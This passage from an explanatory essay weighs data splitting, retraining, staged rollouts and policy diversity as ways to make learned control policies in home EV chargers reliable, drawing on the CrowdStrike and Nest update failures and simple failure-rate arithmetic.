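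Suppose the company can collect 10,000 recordings. If it trains ten policies on 1,000 each, the chance that all ten miss the unusual dip is about one in 22,000, but at least one will almost certainly miss it, leaving at least a tenth of the fleet exposed. A single policy trained on all 10,000 recordings has the same one in 22,000 chance of missing the dip, so pooling the data is better for this kind of flaw.

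Splitting the training data between models can help with other flaws. Cohen and colleagues discuss a theoretical result in which two models, each trained on half of the data, are less likely to both be wrong than one model trained on all of it is to be wrong. Splitting improves the bound on the error by a logarithmic factor, but each model may be less accurate on its own.

If random choices in training cause the failures, training again on the same data can help. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ here measure how much the model's answer depends on the data it happened to receive. For k runs with fresh random choices, Cohen and colleagues prove that

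chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for most data sets. If q is 10 percent and ρ is 1 percent, the bound for four models is 0.8 percent. It holds for at least 90 percent of data sets.

These results cover yes-or-no predictions on cases drawn independently from one source. A control policy's actions also affect the cases it sees next, and recordings from one region on one day are not independent. The warning about missing data should still apply to learned policies in devices, because retraining cannot add a disturbance that is missing from both the records and the simulator. The exact error bounds are less likely to apply.

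### Updating a fleet in stages

During a staged update, part of the fleet runs the new policy while the rest keeps the old one. If the new policy fails, the company can stop the update before it reaches every device.

The security company CrowdStrike did not do this when it sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The file made CrowdStrike's software read a 21st input where only 20 existed, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many of them needed manual repair because they crashed before they could download the corrected version.

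A staged release would have worked well here because the fault appeared almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of those computers and waited an hour, the fault would have affected about 85,000. Customers could already delay new versions of the main program, but that option did not apply to the configuration file. After the failure, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for such files. Staging helps only if it covers the part that fails, so for chargers it would need to cover new price forecasts, settings and trained weights as well as new programs.

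A delayed fault is harder to catch. In December 2015, the smart thermostat maker Nest released a software update with a bug that drained its thermostats' batteries. Co-founder Matt Rogers told the New York Times that the bug took about two weeks to appear. In January 2016, thermostats shut down and left owners with cold homes. Nest's thermostats learn their owners' routines, but what they had learned did not cause the fault. CrowdStrike's failure did not involve a learned control policy either.

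If a company updates its fleet at a steady rate over D days, and a fault appears s days after installation, then

share of the fleet updated when the fault first appears = s / D

If devices fail two weeks after receiving a policy, a two-week rollout would reach every device before the first one failed. A ten-week rollout would reach 20 percent by then. For a million 7 kW chargers, that is 1.4 GW, which is within the loss Britain's grid is planned to withstand.

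The formula assumes that each device fails a fixed time after its own update. If a particular date or a voltage dip triggers the fault instead, all the updated devices can fail together without earlier warning. A company could permanently keep some devices on an older policy, but those devices would keep that policy's flaws. It could instead use the waiting period to test the new policy in a simulator with artificial voltage dips, false prices and future dates, rather than wait for these conditions to occur in people's homes.

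Staging also delays repairs. A slow rollout makes sense for an update that saves owners a little money, but if the old policy could cause a blackout in the next heatwave, the company may need to update everyone within days and accept a greater risk from the new code. Security companies face the same pressure, because attackers can exploit a gap while customers wait for the update.

### What diversity costs

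Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at about N times that of one, and adds that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs. But if the same language model writes or trains all four charging policies, they may contain the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of running different policies.

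Running different policies requires more testing. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 random tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that one policy fails less than 1 percent of the time, so four policies need about 1,200. The policies also need to be tested together, because the car-charging simulation showed that one policy's performance can depend on what its neighbors run. Four policies form six pairs, and updating one can change how it behaves with the other three.

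A flaw in only one policy is easier to contain, because the company can switch the affected devices to another policy already proven in use. A shared flaw takes longer to remove, because engineers have to find and correct it in four different forms, and a fix for one may not work for another. A fleet with one policy needs only one correction, which Waymo could send to all its robotaxis in 13 days.

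Running different policies may also put worse ones into people's homes. Suppose the best available policy fails in 1 percent of dips, and the next three fail in 2, 3 and 4 percent. If each policy controls a quarter of the fleet and the policies fail independently, the average charger fails in 2.5 percent of dips instead of 1 percent. At least a quarter of the fleet fails in 9.7 percent of dips.

But at least half of the fleet fails in only 0.34 percent of dips, compared with 1 percent if every charger runs the best policy. The mix is therefore safer for a grid that can absorb the loss of a quarter of the chargers, though less reliable for the average owner. Shared flaws reduce this advantage. If a common cause made all four policies fail together in 0.5 percent of dips, without changing their individual failure rates, at least half of the fleet would fail in about 0.7 percent. If it did so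 in 0.9 percent of dips, the mix would be no safer for the grid than the best policy alone.
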